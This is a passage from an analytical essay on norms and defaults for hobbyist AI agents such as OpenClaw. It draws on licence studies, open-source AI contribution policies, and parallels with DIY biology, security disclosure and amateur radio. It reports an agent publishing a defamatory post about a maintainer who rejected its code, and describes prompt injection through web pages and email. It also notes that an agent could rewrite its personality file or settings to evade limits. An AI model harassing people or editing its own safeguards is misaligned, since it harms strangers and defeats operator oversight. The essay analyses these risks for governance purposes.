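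The licence for BLOOM, an open-weight model that a large group of volunteer researchers released in 2022, forbids using it to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". If MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh had come from a model with that clause, the model's owner would have had to show that its model, and not one of the others the operator used, wrote the post. To enforce the clause, it would then have had to find the anonymous operator and sue them on behalf of a stranger.

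Estimates of how common use-restricting licences are depend on how licences are classified. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, analysed about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, almost 650,000 of them licensed. They put use-restricting licences at 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences at 61.5%. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, put licences written for AI models, most of which restrict use, at 19%. The most popular models may be less likely to have use-restricting licences. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) reports that RAIL licences were the second most common type in January 2024, but only the fourth by downloads.

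McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where anyone could put together a RAIL licence from ten fixed clauses and fifteen optional ones. People used it to make 308 licences in 14 months, with almost no advertising, so some developers clearly want to set limits. The most popular clauses included those against deceiving people, breaking the law and spreading malware.

There is much less evidence that anyone follows them. McDuff and colleagues favour these licences but describe the tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking" and note that no court has tested the clauses. Whether copyright protects a model's trained parameters is also unsettled. If it doesn't, the owner has only a contract with whoever accepted the terms, and no claim against someone who got a copy from a friend.

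Jewitt and colleagues followed licences from popular models into the programs that use them. They searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned any of about 9,100 models, checked that the code called the model, and read the licence files of the roughly 136,000 projects that called one. In 35.5% of the steps from model to program, a more permissive licence replaced a restrictive one. When a model's licence restricted use, the program kept a licence of that type in only 0.4% of steps.

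The 0.4% figure probably overstates the problem. Many of these programs include only the model's name, and each user downloads the model separately under its original terms, so a permissive licence on the program covers only the program. Still, a user who reads just that licence won't learn that the model has conditions. Carelessness seems a likelier explanation than defiance, since Jewitt and colleagues calculate that choosing a different licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications.

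People who adapt a model and pass on the result are distributing a version of the original, so licence terms on distribution apply to them. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to include the original agreement. Yet *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to shift from restrictive to permissive as models are adapted.

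Owners also can't add a restriction once they have released something under an ordinary open-source licence. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, give the example of WizardLM 2, a language model that Microsoft released under such a licence and deleted soon afterwards because the company had skipped a safety test. By then people had downloaded the model and shared it again, and the licence allowed them to keep doing so. Gagnon and colleagues, most of them lawyers, propose licences that would let an owner add restrictions or withdraw the model later. The owner would have to act in good faith, treat everyone alike and allow time to comply. They concede that changing the licence file alone would probably not reach everyone downstream.

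Some model makers have moved towards openness. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion switched from a restrictive licence to an open one, but later returned to a restrictive one. Hobbyists can avoid use restrictions by choosing a model that has none, such as many of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the restrictions are hardly stronger than norms.

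### What openness provides in return

Open-source developers accept these drawbacks partly because openness lets outsiders check the software. The Northeastern team that broke into six OpenClaw agents could install them and publish what went wrong without anyone's permission, whereas METR's investigators needed OpenAI's permission. A participant in the deepfake study gave the example of someone who had turned the original face-swapping algorithm into a closed app and hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

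Openness also gives more people access. In a paper on a workshop of researchers, officials and open-source advocates, Smith and colleagues list faster research, cheaper entry for newcomers and outside auditing as benefits. They mention the French government's investment in scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads, as a way to help smaller firms adopt AI. The leaders of the deepfake project had similar motives. One wanted to make an "impenetrable area of computer science" accessible to ordinary people.

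The strongest reason is that a company able to refuse customers can also decide which subjects they may discuss, as Moonshot appeared to do when its servers cut off an agent's replies about Hong Kong. Someone running an open-weight model at home can't be cut off like that, although the model may still have its maker's views trained into it. Licence restrictions give their author some of the same power, and Lerna's blacklist shows how quickly people disagree about who belongs on one.

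Openness does not always bring these benefits. Smith and colleagues point out that few organizations still have the computing power needed to build large models, and that big firms can strengthen their position by releasing some things and withholding others. The workshop's participants disagreed about whether openness is good in itself or only as a means to something else.

Also, not all the benefits depend on freedom zero. Outsiders can audit a program if they may read and test it, even if its licence forbids using it for harassment. Free-software licences bundle the right to read and test with unrestricted use, as Widder and colleagues observe, but a licence could grant one without the other. Protection against a supplier who cuts people off does depend on freedom zero, and so does some of the wider access. The distinction hardly matters for a norm such as reading an agent's posts before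 they go out, because operators can adopt the norm without a licence change.

### Rules at the project's own door

Freedom zero lets anyone use a project's code, but maintainers don't have to accept what users send back. Many have recently written rules about AI-generated code. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) found such a policy in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects they searched, and added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 92 separate policy files whose history they traced, 84 dated from 2026, and about half had already changed.

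The policies are more welcoming than the public quarrels suggest. Of the 281, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Two-thirds require a person to be closely involved, usually by understanding, reviewing and testing the code, and almost half require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Projects are stricter about AI in conversation, which 27.8% forbid and 13.9% permit. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang and He (2026) examined 67 prominent projects and trace the pressure behind these rules to AI having made code easier to produce but no easier to review.

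Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden", but their data give this limited support, since they recorded a rule against such agents only 26 times. Several of those rules name OpenClaw. OpenClaw's own project, by contrast, calls AI-written pull requests "first-class citizens", provided contributors are open about using AI.

Manita and Amari (2026) compare six organisations' policies in more depth in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*. They score each policy from 0 to 5 on six dimensions. A policy scores 0 if it does not address the subject, 3 if it has a binding rule that does not distinguish agents from people using AI, 4 if the binding rule covers agents explicitly, and 5 if it also has some means of checking or enforcing that rule.

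| | Disclosure | Responsibility | Human oversight | Licensing | Enforcement | Reviewers' workload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| matplotlib | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| OpenInfra | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| SymPy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Apache | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Apache and the Linux Foundation, which look after many projects, worry about who owns AI-written code and require no human oversight. The volunteer-reviewed projects matplotlib and SymPy have strict rules on oversight but almost none on ownership. LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages, expects contributors to be able to answer questions about their code during review. Manita and Amari interpret this as answering without consulting the AI again, and consider it stricter than the human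 oversight that European law requires for high-risk systems.

One rule spread and became stricter without any outside authority requiring it. In June 2023, Apache recommended that contributors add the label "Generated-by" to code written with AI. OpenInfra, a foundation for cloud-computing software, later adopted the label, made it compulsory and added a second one, "Assisted-By", for lighter use of AI. Other projects have not agreed on a rule. RustPython requires contributors to name the AI tool in their commit messages, while the maintainers of requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove any tag that credits an AI as co-author. A newcomer who follows one project's rules in good faith can therefore break another's.

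Manita and Amari report that matplotlib's was the only one of the six policies that anyone enforced against MJ Rathbun, but the agent is known to have submitted code to only two of the six projects. The other was SymPy, an algebra library, whose policy, merged weeks earlier, covered people using AI tools and did not mention agents acting alone. Volunteers there recognised the account, warned each other and rejected the code anyway. A written ban evidently wasn't necessary for a refusal, though it spares maintainers an argument. The scores come from two researchers applying their own scale, and one of them had proposed amending SymPy's policy to cover agents acting alone. The project closed the proposal without merging it, and as of 7 May 2026 the policy still did not cover them.

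The main weakness of refusal as a sanction is that it takes time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool used by many programs, had for years paid people who reported security holes. He ended the payments in February 2026, when reports were arriving at about eight times the normal rate and none were valid, compared with more than 15% in the past. As a result, honest researchers also lost their reward.

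Manita and Amari found no limits on the volume of contributions in any of the six policies, but Hora and colleagues found a few in a larger sample. Kilo Code allows each contributor at most three open pull requests at a time, and PocketBase has temporarily stopped accepting them from strangers. Ghostty, a terminal program, puts people who submit bad AI-written code on a public list, which other projects may also use. This is the closest open source has come to a shared sanction, though it works only on people with a reputation to lose. Such rules may also keep out beginners whose work only looks AI-generated, and Hora and colleagues think nobody yet knows how often that happens.

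Better tools could make it easier for projects to refuse contributions. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, audited 50 GitHub projects and found none with a consistent system for checking contributions made with AI agents. They designed a file in which a project states its risks and the evidence it wants, so that a contributor's agent can prepare that evidence before anyone reviews the code. In a test with 15 reviewers, they identified the exact risk category in 37 of 38 cases with the new material and in 15 of 37 without it. The trial was small and tested the researchers' own design, and the contributors had every reason to cooperate.

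These rules don't bind an agent once it has left the project. A refused agent can submit the same code elsewhere, come back under another name, or, as the licence expressly allows, fork the project and publish its own version. It can also blog about the person who refused it. Manita and Amari found no contribution policy that deals with such posts, and it is hard to see how one could, since the project doesn't control the agent's blog.

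llama.cpp, a free program that many people use to run open-weight models on their own computers, shows both sides of a maintainer's position. Its contribution guide tells any OpenClaw agent working without human oversight to stop, and to update its memory so that it leaves the project alone in future. Under the program's licence, the same agent may use llama.cpp to run its model day and night.

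## Amateur biologists, independent hackers and radio amateurs

Some amateurs had hobbies that could hurt strangers before people began building AI agents. Hobbyist biologists edit genes in garages, independent hackers look for security holes in other people's software, and radio amateurs can drown out a fire crew's radio. Hackers and radio amateurs have developed norms that hold up fairly well, but the norms of amateur biologists have worked inside shared laboratories and hardly anywhere else.

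### Amateur biology

In 2008, Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell started DIYbio.org, a message board for people who wanted to do biology outside universities and companies. Small groups met in bars to extract DNA from strawberries. Laboratory equipment was sold cheaply on eBay, and within about two years some groups had pooled their money to open shared laboratories, first in Brooklyn and then in Sunnyvale, California.

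According to *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023), FBI agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion that they held dangerous chemicals. From 2009 the bureau tried persuasion instead, sending observers to meetings and running yearly conferences with safety training. Some laboratories began telling its agents about their events and experiments. Bobe joked in 2010 that 30% of the people on the DIYbio mailing list were spammers and the other 70% were law enforcement. Amateurs therefore had a strong reason to show that they could govern themselves.

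In 2011, DIYbio.org held two congresses to write a code of ethics, one in London for European groups and one in San Francisco for North American ones. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* reports that the organisers had wanted a single global code but ended up with two. Many groups list or link to the codes on their websites. But at least one member objected, in a comment preserved on diyhpl.us (2011), that the process was "far too private" and did not represent the online community, which was the main one.

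Both codes fit on a page. Each code's only words on safety are "Adopt safe practices". The European code also asks people to admit that they don't know everything and to remain accountable for their actions. Nobody has formally revised either code since, according to the project's page, *DIYbio Code of Ethics*. Rules this general make weak norms, because members can't tell whether someone has broken them. People can much more easily check whether they have followed a rule to read their agent's posts before they go out.

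The shared laboratories have specific rules. BioCurious, in Sunnyvale, bans injecting people or taking samples from them, requires members to declare every reagent (chemical or biological ingredient) they bring in, and keeps modified organisms in the laboratory that made them. Its safety committee can approve, change or reject an experiment, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. At Genspace, in Brooklyn, directors vet each new member and project. A member who ignores the rules can lose access to the workspace, the equipment and the other members. Mehlman and colleagues found that exclusion from laboratories and events was the community's only formal sanction.

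Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013) surveyed 359 amateur biologists online in early 2013 for *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*. About 92% worked at least partly in group spaces, and the other 8% worked only at home. In the previous two years, 45% had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised a gene. Of the 210 who answered a question about risk, 12 had worked with organisms that need more than minimal precautions. Three-quarters opposed extra government oversight at the time, though 43% thought there should be some in future.

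These results are reassuring, but people who work alone and in secret are the least likely to answer a survey. Grushkin had also co-founded Genspace, so he had an interest in the answer. And the low level of harm may have more to do with the difficulty of biology than with anyone's norms, since most respondents were still learning the basics and lacked the skill to make a dangerous organism.

Companies that make DNA to order add another barrier by screening for dangerous sequences, and many agree to ship only to business addresses. But amateurs told Mehlman and colleagues that suppliers don't check whether the business is real, so a made-up company name is enough to get a parcel delivered to a home.

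### Zayner and He

The best-known breach was by Josie Zayner, then known as Josiah, who belonged to no laboratory that could expel her. She has a doctorate in biophysics and had worked at NASA before running The Odin, a company that sells gene-editing kits to the public. At a San Francisco conference in October 2017, she livestreamed herself injecting her forearm with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, in the hope of disabling a gene that limits muscle growth. The injection made her famous, though her muscles did not grow.

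Others then copied her. A few months later, at another conference, the head of a small biotech company injected himself on stage with an untested herpes treatment. *A Biohacker Regrets Publicly Injecting Himself With CRISPR* reports that Zayner, watching this, realised things had gone too far. She had "no doubt" that one of these experiments would eventually injure somebody.

The authorities did very little. The US Food and Drug Administration stated in 2017 that selling kits for do-it-yourself gene therapy was illegal, but as of 2023 it had taken no action against any individual. In 2019, California investigated a complaint that Zayner was practising medicine without a licence (*California investigating 'biohacker' who self-injected CRISPR tech*, Becker's Hospital Review), but closed the case within months. The state also passed a law that year requiring a warning label on gene therapy kits,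 although *MIT Technology Review* found no kit on sale that met the law's definition. Zayner kept her company, customers and audience, all of which probably benefited from the breach.

He Jiankui, a professor in Shenzhen, had far more to lose. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and his university dismissed him. The Chinese government charged him with illegal medical practices, and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*.

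The two cases differ in more than the person's job. Zayner risked her own arm, while He Jiankui altered two children who could not consent, and any community would punish his act more severely. His heaviest penalty also came from a criminal court, which could have jailed an amateur too. Professional norms did not stop him, and several American scientists who knew of his plans beforehand kept quiet. Still, his university could dismiss him within weeks, and nobody had comparable power over Zayner.

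The pressure on He's norm now comes from companies. Making gene-edited babies is still illegal in the United States, but a New York startup, Origin Genomics, hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). Its founder, Cathy Tie, had earlier launched the Los Angeles Project with Zayner (Center for Genetics and Society, *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*). That company has discussed making rabbits that glow in the dark. A California bill to ban the sale of pets edited for looks passed the state Assembly unanimously, then stalled in a Senate committee over possible court costs (Prada, 2026, *How California Just Cleared the Way for 'Glow-in-the-Dark Rabbits'*).

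The amateur movement has broken up into local groups. DIYbio.org all but stopped operating in 2018, and its volunteer service that answered safety questions had closed because liability insurance cost too much. For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022. British groups had lost members after the pandemic began, Montreal's community laboratory had closed its space, and Toronto's group had apparently gone dormant. The movement's directory still lists 64 community laboratories, according to *diy biology a risk in the making*.

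In May 2026, someone on the old mailing list asked what had killed the movement. Randall (2026), who co-founded a community laboratory in North Carolina, replied that it "just went local". His laboratory has eight or nine active members, and he suspects that some have never heard of the list. A laboratory this size can easily enforce its own rules, but it has no way to pass a new norm on to other laboratories. In August, DIYbio.org revived its newsletter. According to *DIYbio Monthly, Issue #1* (2026), AI helps to select the contents and a person reviews them before publication, a habit that agent operators need too.

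A community can still organise quickly when it has money and a common project. During the pandemic, the online platform Just One Giant Lab set up a biosafety board with outside experts and published guidelines for amateurs working on COVID-19. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* calls this a significant achievement and credits it to a decade of earlier work that outside funders had largely paid for.

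### Security research

Independent hackers had much worse relations with the people around them at first. A hacker who finds a flaw in a program can tell the firm that makes the program, tell everybody, or sell the information. In the 1990s, many firms ignored private reports or threatened to sue. Hackers responded with "full disclosure", publishing the details at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993. This shamed firms into fixing their software, but it also showed criminals how to break in before a fix existed. In 2001 a Microsoft security manager, Scott Culp, called the practice "information anarchy".

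The quarrel over disclosing security flaws went on for years. In 2005, the researcher Michael Lynn planned a talk on a serious weakness in Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Cisco and Lynn's employer tried to stop him, so he resigned and gave the talk anyway. They sued him the same day. Lynn settled by agreeing not to discuss the flaw further, but the talk had already made it widely known.

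The two sides gradually settled on what people now call coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the firm fixes it, and then both publish. Several additions made this attractive enough to last:

- **Deadlines.** If the firm does nothing, the finder publishes anyway. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and Google's Project Zero team has used 90 days since 2014.
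- **Credit.** The firm names the finder in its security notice, which helps the finder get work.
- **Bounties.** Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for serious flaws in 2004. Google followed in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013.
- **Safe harbour.** Firms promise not to sue people who follow the stated rules. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge security research done in good faith.

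The norm works because each side can hurt the other. A firm that ignores reports risks early publication, and a hacker who publishes without warning loses credit and money and may face a lawsuit. It also works for people who use pseudonyms, because bounty platforms keep a record for each handle and invite hackers with good records to private, less crowded programmes. This gives hackers a reason to protect the reputation of their handles.

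In a survey that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in 2016, 92% of the security researchers who answered said they generally followed some form of coordinated disclosure. Only 15% expected a bounty, while 70% expected the firm to keep them informed. Sixty percent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not report a flaw to a firm. The respondents volunteered, and people who sell flaws in secret rarely answer such surveys, so 92% is surely too high for all hackers and is better evidence of what the visible community thinks it ought to do.

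Records of what firms did are more reliable. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its deadline between 2019 and 2021, and the firms fixed 93% of them. But these were mostly large companies dealing with a famous team at Google. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that fewer than one in ten makers of internet-connected consumer gadgets had a public policy for receiving reports of flaws in 2018, and only a little over a quarter had one in 2022.

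Hackers who reject the norm can sell what they find to brokers. In 2019, a broker called Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without the owner doing anything. Bounties can also attract worthless reports, which overwhelmed the programme run by curl's maintainer. Even so, independent hackers went from open conflict to a norm that most of the visible ones accept, without licences, exams or a body that can strike anyone off.

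### Amateur radio

Radio amateurs have all of those things. Before 1912 anyone in the United States could transmit, and the Navy complained that hobbyists were jamming its signals and sending false messages. The Radio Act of 1912 required amateurs to hold a licence and moved them to wavelengths that experts thought nearly useless. Amateurs soon showed that those wavelengths could carry signals across oceans.

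The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) now issues the licences, but hobbyists run the exams. Licensed volunteers give a written test, using questions that other volunteers have prepared. The entry-level exam has 35 questions, and a candidate needs 26 right answers. More than 700,000 Americans hold a licence.

Radio amateurs share their frequencies, and no one owns a channel. If one person transmits carelessly, others can't talk, so bad behaviour usually hurts other amateurs most, and they notice it. A station must give its call sign, the identifying code on its licence, at least every ten minutes and at the end of a conversation. Amateurs may not encrypt messages to hide their meaning, so anyone can listen in. If someone leaves out the call sign, others can trace the signal with directional antennas, which some clubs practise as a sport.

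Radio amateurs do most of the correcting themselves. Under an agreement with the FCC, the American Radio Relay League, the national association, trains volunteers who listen to the bands. They write to people who break the rules, send notes of praise to especially good operators, and pass serious cases to the FCC, which can fine people or take away their licences. In 2022 it proposed a $34,000 fine for a licensed amateur who transmitted on a fire crew's frequencies during an Idaho wildfire. Such cases are rare and slow, and anyone can buy a cheap handheld radio without showing a licence, so the threat is credible mainly to people who value the hobby.

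Citizens band (CB) radio, a short-range service that the FCC opened to the general public in 1958, required a licence but, unlike amateur radio, no exam. Millions of Americans bought sets during the craze of the 1970s. Many never applied for a licence, used nicknames instead of call signs, and added illegal amplifiers. The FCC could not keep up and dropped the individual licence in 1983. Both services had a regulator, and the users of both shared scarce frequencies. But radio amateurs had more to lose by misbehaving, because they had studied for an exam and had years of contacts under one call sign, while a CB user with a nickname had invested only an afternoon and the price of the set.

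### The conditions compared

The table sets out five features that might explain why these norms held or failed, with agent builders alongside.

| | Amateur biology | Security research | Amateur radio | Agent builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place to meet | Shared laboratories; a mailing list that few now use | Conferences, mailing lists, bounty platforms | Clubs, and the airwaves themselves | GitHub and chat servers, for those who join in |
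| Benefit that others can withhold | Laboratory space and equipment | Credit, payment, protection from lawsuits | The licence | Help, esteem, acceptance of code |
| Visible breaches | Inside shared laboratories | When someone publishes early, but not when someone sells in secret | Usually, since anyone can listen | What the agent does in public, though often not whose agent it is |
| Physical bottleneck | DNA suppliers, which are easy to deceive | None | Limited frequencies | None for an agent that runs at home on an open-weight model |
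| Shared interest in avoiding regulation | Strong after the FBI raids | Strong, since hackers risked prison | Strong, since companies want the frequencies | Weak among operators, stronger among maintainers |

Four communities, counting CB, can't show which features matter most, but they rule out some simple answers. A physical bottleneck is neither necessary nor sufficient for norms to hold, since security researchers never had one and CB users' norms collapsed despite one. Amateur biologists had places to meet and a strong wish to avoid regulation, which led to a code but gave them no influence over Zayner. Norms held best in communities that could withhold something members badly wanted and could usually see who had misbehaved. Mehlman and colleagues doubt that disapproval and banishment will deter everyone, and suggest this may be why none of the similar hobbies they looked at relies entirely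 on self-regulation.

Agent builders have places to meet, such as OpenClaw's GitHub project. Thousands of people take part in it, but most operators probably never do. An operator who installs the software and never visits the project again is more like a CB user than a radio amateur. In 2013 only 8% of surveyed amateur biologists worked exclusively at home, but people normally run home-built agents that way.

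Agent builders can withhold only small benefits from each other. Most operators never submit code that a project could refuse, and they can get help with the set-up elsewhere. Amateur rocketry's two national associations offer members liability insurance, and Mehlman and colleagues propose something similar for biologists who submit their experiments for review. An association of agent operators could likewise insure those who follow its rules, but few would join unless they thought somebody might sue them. The companies that supply models and hosting could withhold a larger benefit, but they are not peers of the builders.

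Breaches of norms are only partly visible. People could read MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh within hours, but they couldn't see the instructions behind it or who had written them. The contact address suggested earlier as a norm would work like a radio call sign. Radio amateurs give their call signs partly because others notice when one is missing and can track down the signal, but website operators can't tell an agent without a contact address from a person who would rather not give one.

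Agent operators also lack the radio amateurs' everyday reason to correct each other. Bad radio manners spoil the band for other amateurs, but an agent that harasses a volunteer or fills a project with poor code doesn't directly harm other operators. The people it harms, such as open-source maintainers, are mostly outside the hobby. Operators would all suffer if websites began blocking all agents, or if a government required licences because of a few bad cases. That gives them a common interest, as the FBI raids did for biologists, but so far the threat is more distant.

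Security research looks like the most useful model, because it started with anonymous people who needed no licence and faced no central point of control. Its rules for reporting flaws apply directly to agent frameworks, since a flaw in a framework is an ordinary software flaw. Its incentives are harder to extend to how people run their agents. Firms want to buy unreported flaws from hackers, but an operator who reads an agent's posts before they go out has nothing to sell, and a stranger whom this protects from an attack never learns of it.

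Safe harbour may be the easiest part to borrow. At present, an operator whose agent causes harm has good reason to delete the account and say nothing. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward after six days, and only anonymously. GitHub or a similar site could promise not to ban operators who promptly report what their agent did, publish its instructions and logs, and repair what they can. This wouldn't stop people who cause harm on purpose, but it could encourage careless operators to come forward, and their reports would show others which habits prevent harm.

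## A few maintainers and the defaults they set

An operator who installs OpenClaw and never visits the project again won't pick up norms from other builders, but their agent still runs with the permissions, warnings and starter personality file that the maintainers chose. If only those maintainers adopted a norm, it could change the behavior of many agents. Operators who left the defaults alone wouldn't be following a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because they would have no beliefs about what other operators do.

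### How much a default decides

A default is the setting a program uses until somebody changes it. Many people never find the setting, and many who find it take it as advice from whoever wrote the program. Jared Spool, a usability consultant, collected the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5% had changed anything. Automatic saving was off because a programmer had filled the file with zeroes, expecting somebody to supply the real defaults later, and nobody had. The users Spool interviewed assumed Microsoft had a reason for leaving it off.

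Defaults also matter when more is at stake. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Participation among these employees was 86%, compared with 49% among people hired shortly before the change, who had to opt in. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found a fairly large average effect, though some defaults made no difference and a few backfired.

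Nobody seems to have counted how many OpenClaw operators change their agent's permissions. Early users were enthusiasts, who probably change more settings than Word users do. But newer users include many beginners, and version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, shows them fewer choices. According to OpenClaw's announcement, its developers cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup so that people reach a first conversation faster.

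Defaults are much better at reducing harms that add up across cases than at preventing harms that take only one breach. Suppose that 10,000 operators each have a 0.001 chance per year of letting an agent defame somebody, and the maintainers add a default that holds every post about a named person until the operator has read it. If 90% leave it on and it always works for them, the expected number of cases per year falls from 10 to 1. For a harm that takes only one breach, the same default lowers the chance of at least one breach only from nearly 100% to 63%. The 1,000 people who switch it off are also unlikely to be typical. If each had a 0.003 chance, there would be 3 expected cases and a 95% chance of at least one.

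### Who sets them

Open-source projects usually have many contributors and few decision-makers. Audris Mockus and colleagues studied the Apache web server and found that nearly 400 people had contributed code, but the top 15 developers had written 88% of the added lines.

OpenClaw seems unusually open in its number of contributors, but only a few people can accept changes. Version 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and included more than 16,000 pull requests, about half of all the project had ever merged. In *State of the Claw*, a talk from the spring of 2026, Steinberger described a project with about 30,000 commits and nearly 2,000 contributors that still relied on a few people to make decisions and merge changes. Every release used to go through him alone, but by the time of OpenClaw's account of its security work that spring, he shared the job with one employee of the foundation.

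OpenClaw's backers promised the foundation in February, when OpenAI hired Steinberger, and announced it as a working non-profit in July. It has sponsors but no owners, and its first staff list includes six engineers. Its donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan, which is the largest. The foundation aims to be neutral among models and laboratories. A norm could become part of the product through its councils on subjects such as agent identity and enterprise deployment. Steinberger keeps the final say on technical decisions, and OpenClaw's announcement mentions no way for operators, or people harmed by agents, to overrule him.

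The person who sets the defaults is therefore fairly easy to reach. Unlike most hobbyist builders, Steinberger is publicly known and has an employer and colleagues who work on AI for a living. It is unclear whether those colleagues expect him to make agents ask permission more often.

### What version 2.0 ships with

In OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, a documentation page from September 2026, the maintainers describe a personal assistant for one trusted operator. The main defaults follow from that picture:

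| Setting | Default | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Connections from other computers | Closed; the operator must set up a login to open them | Operator |
| Private messages from unknown people | Ignored on most chat apps until the operator approves the sender | Operator |
| Sandbox, a sealed-off space in which commands run | Off | Operator, and anyone the commands affect |
| Approval before a command runs | Off | Operator, and anyone the commands affect |
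| Sending messages to other conversations and chat apps | Allowed | The people who receive them |

By October, OpenClaw's *Security* opened with the claim that the program "ships with conservative defaults". That is fair for the defaults on contacting the agent, apart from exceptions the maintainers list, such as the packaged version for containers, which accepts outside connections by default. The defaults for what the agent may do are permissive, and TechSpot noted in its report on 2.0 that the sandbox was still off.

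In the July version of OpenClaw's *Security*, the maintainers call its default of running commands without approval "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user experience, and not a vulnerability by itself. AutoGPT's default in 2023 was to ask for approval.

There are decent arguments for OpenClaw's choice. An agent working at three in the morning has nobody to ask, and a person who gets forty requests a day soon approves them without reading. But a framework could let the agent tidy files freely and require approval only before it publishes something or writes to a person for the first time. Version 2.0 already has some of the features this would need. One-time approvals now expire if a scheduled job changes what it does, and according to OpenClaw's release notes, operators can see which standing permissions each recurring job holds. These features mostly help people who have turned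 approvals on.

The maintainers write on the July page that most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They tell operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated. Limiting who can write to the agent isn't enough, because a web page or an email can also contain hostile instructions. Written instructions to the model are only "soft guidance", and firm limits have to come from tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxes.

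By that standard, OpenClaw's protection for strangers is soft, because the starter personality file recommends asking before acting externally, but the agent can rewrite that file. Code keeps strangers' private messages from reaching the model. The maintainers have put one firm limit on the agent's power over itself by blocking its settings tool from changing the rules on command approval. However, an agent with an unsandboxed shell on the same machine could presumably edit the settings file directly.

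Following all of the project's advice at once can also be hard. The July page warns operators against using small or old models for agents that have tools or read untrusted material. But an operator who followed the maintainers' money-saving tip for heartbeats and their sample checklist would have email checked every half hour by the model least able to resist a hostile message.

Operators who want a stricter agent can paste in a ready-made configuration that the maintainers advertise as taking 60 seconds. It turns off shell commands, file access and scheduled jobs, which are much of what people install OpenClaw for. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that this is the fundamental tension in such systems, because more access makes an agent both more fun and more dangerous.

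Version 2.0 made some defaults more cautious. According to Pogorelec's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026), setup now stops a network installation that would expose the agent without a login, and it requires the operator to acknowledge the risks. The release also masks passwords and keys to keep them out of the chat history, but it stores them unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Register. The next release loosened a default. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, an agent outside a sandbox can now work with all of its other sessions, and people who share an agent have to narrow that access themselves.

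### The security record

From 10 January to 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that their senders had marked critical. The average of about 12 reports a day is lower than the 16.6 Steinberger had given in his talk, so his claim that reports were slowing down seems right. He blames much of the volume on AI-written reports and on researchers who want the prestige of finding a flaw in such a famous program.

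These figures depend on what the maintainers count as a flaw. Their list of reports to close without action includes cases where hostile text only persuades the model to do something, without getting past a login, a sandbox or a permission rule. This is reasonable, because nobody knows how to make models reliably resist such text, and a project that accepted every example would be overwhelmed. But it also means that an agent could defame a stranger without OpenClaw having a vulnerability under the maintainers' definition.

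Steinberger disputes the Northeastern study, in which researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents, on similar grounds. He complains that the team gave the agents administrator rights, broad shell access and no sandbox, disabled the guardrails, and then wrote as if these were the default settings. He is wrong about part of this, at least going by the documentation since July, because agents do run commands without a sandbox or approval by default. His better point is that the team let twenty people talk to agents designed for one, although an agent ignores private messages from strangers by default. Still, most operators who connect an email account will expose their agents to strangers' messages through it.

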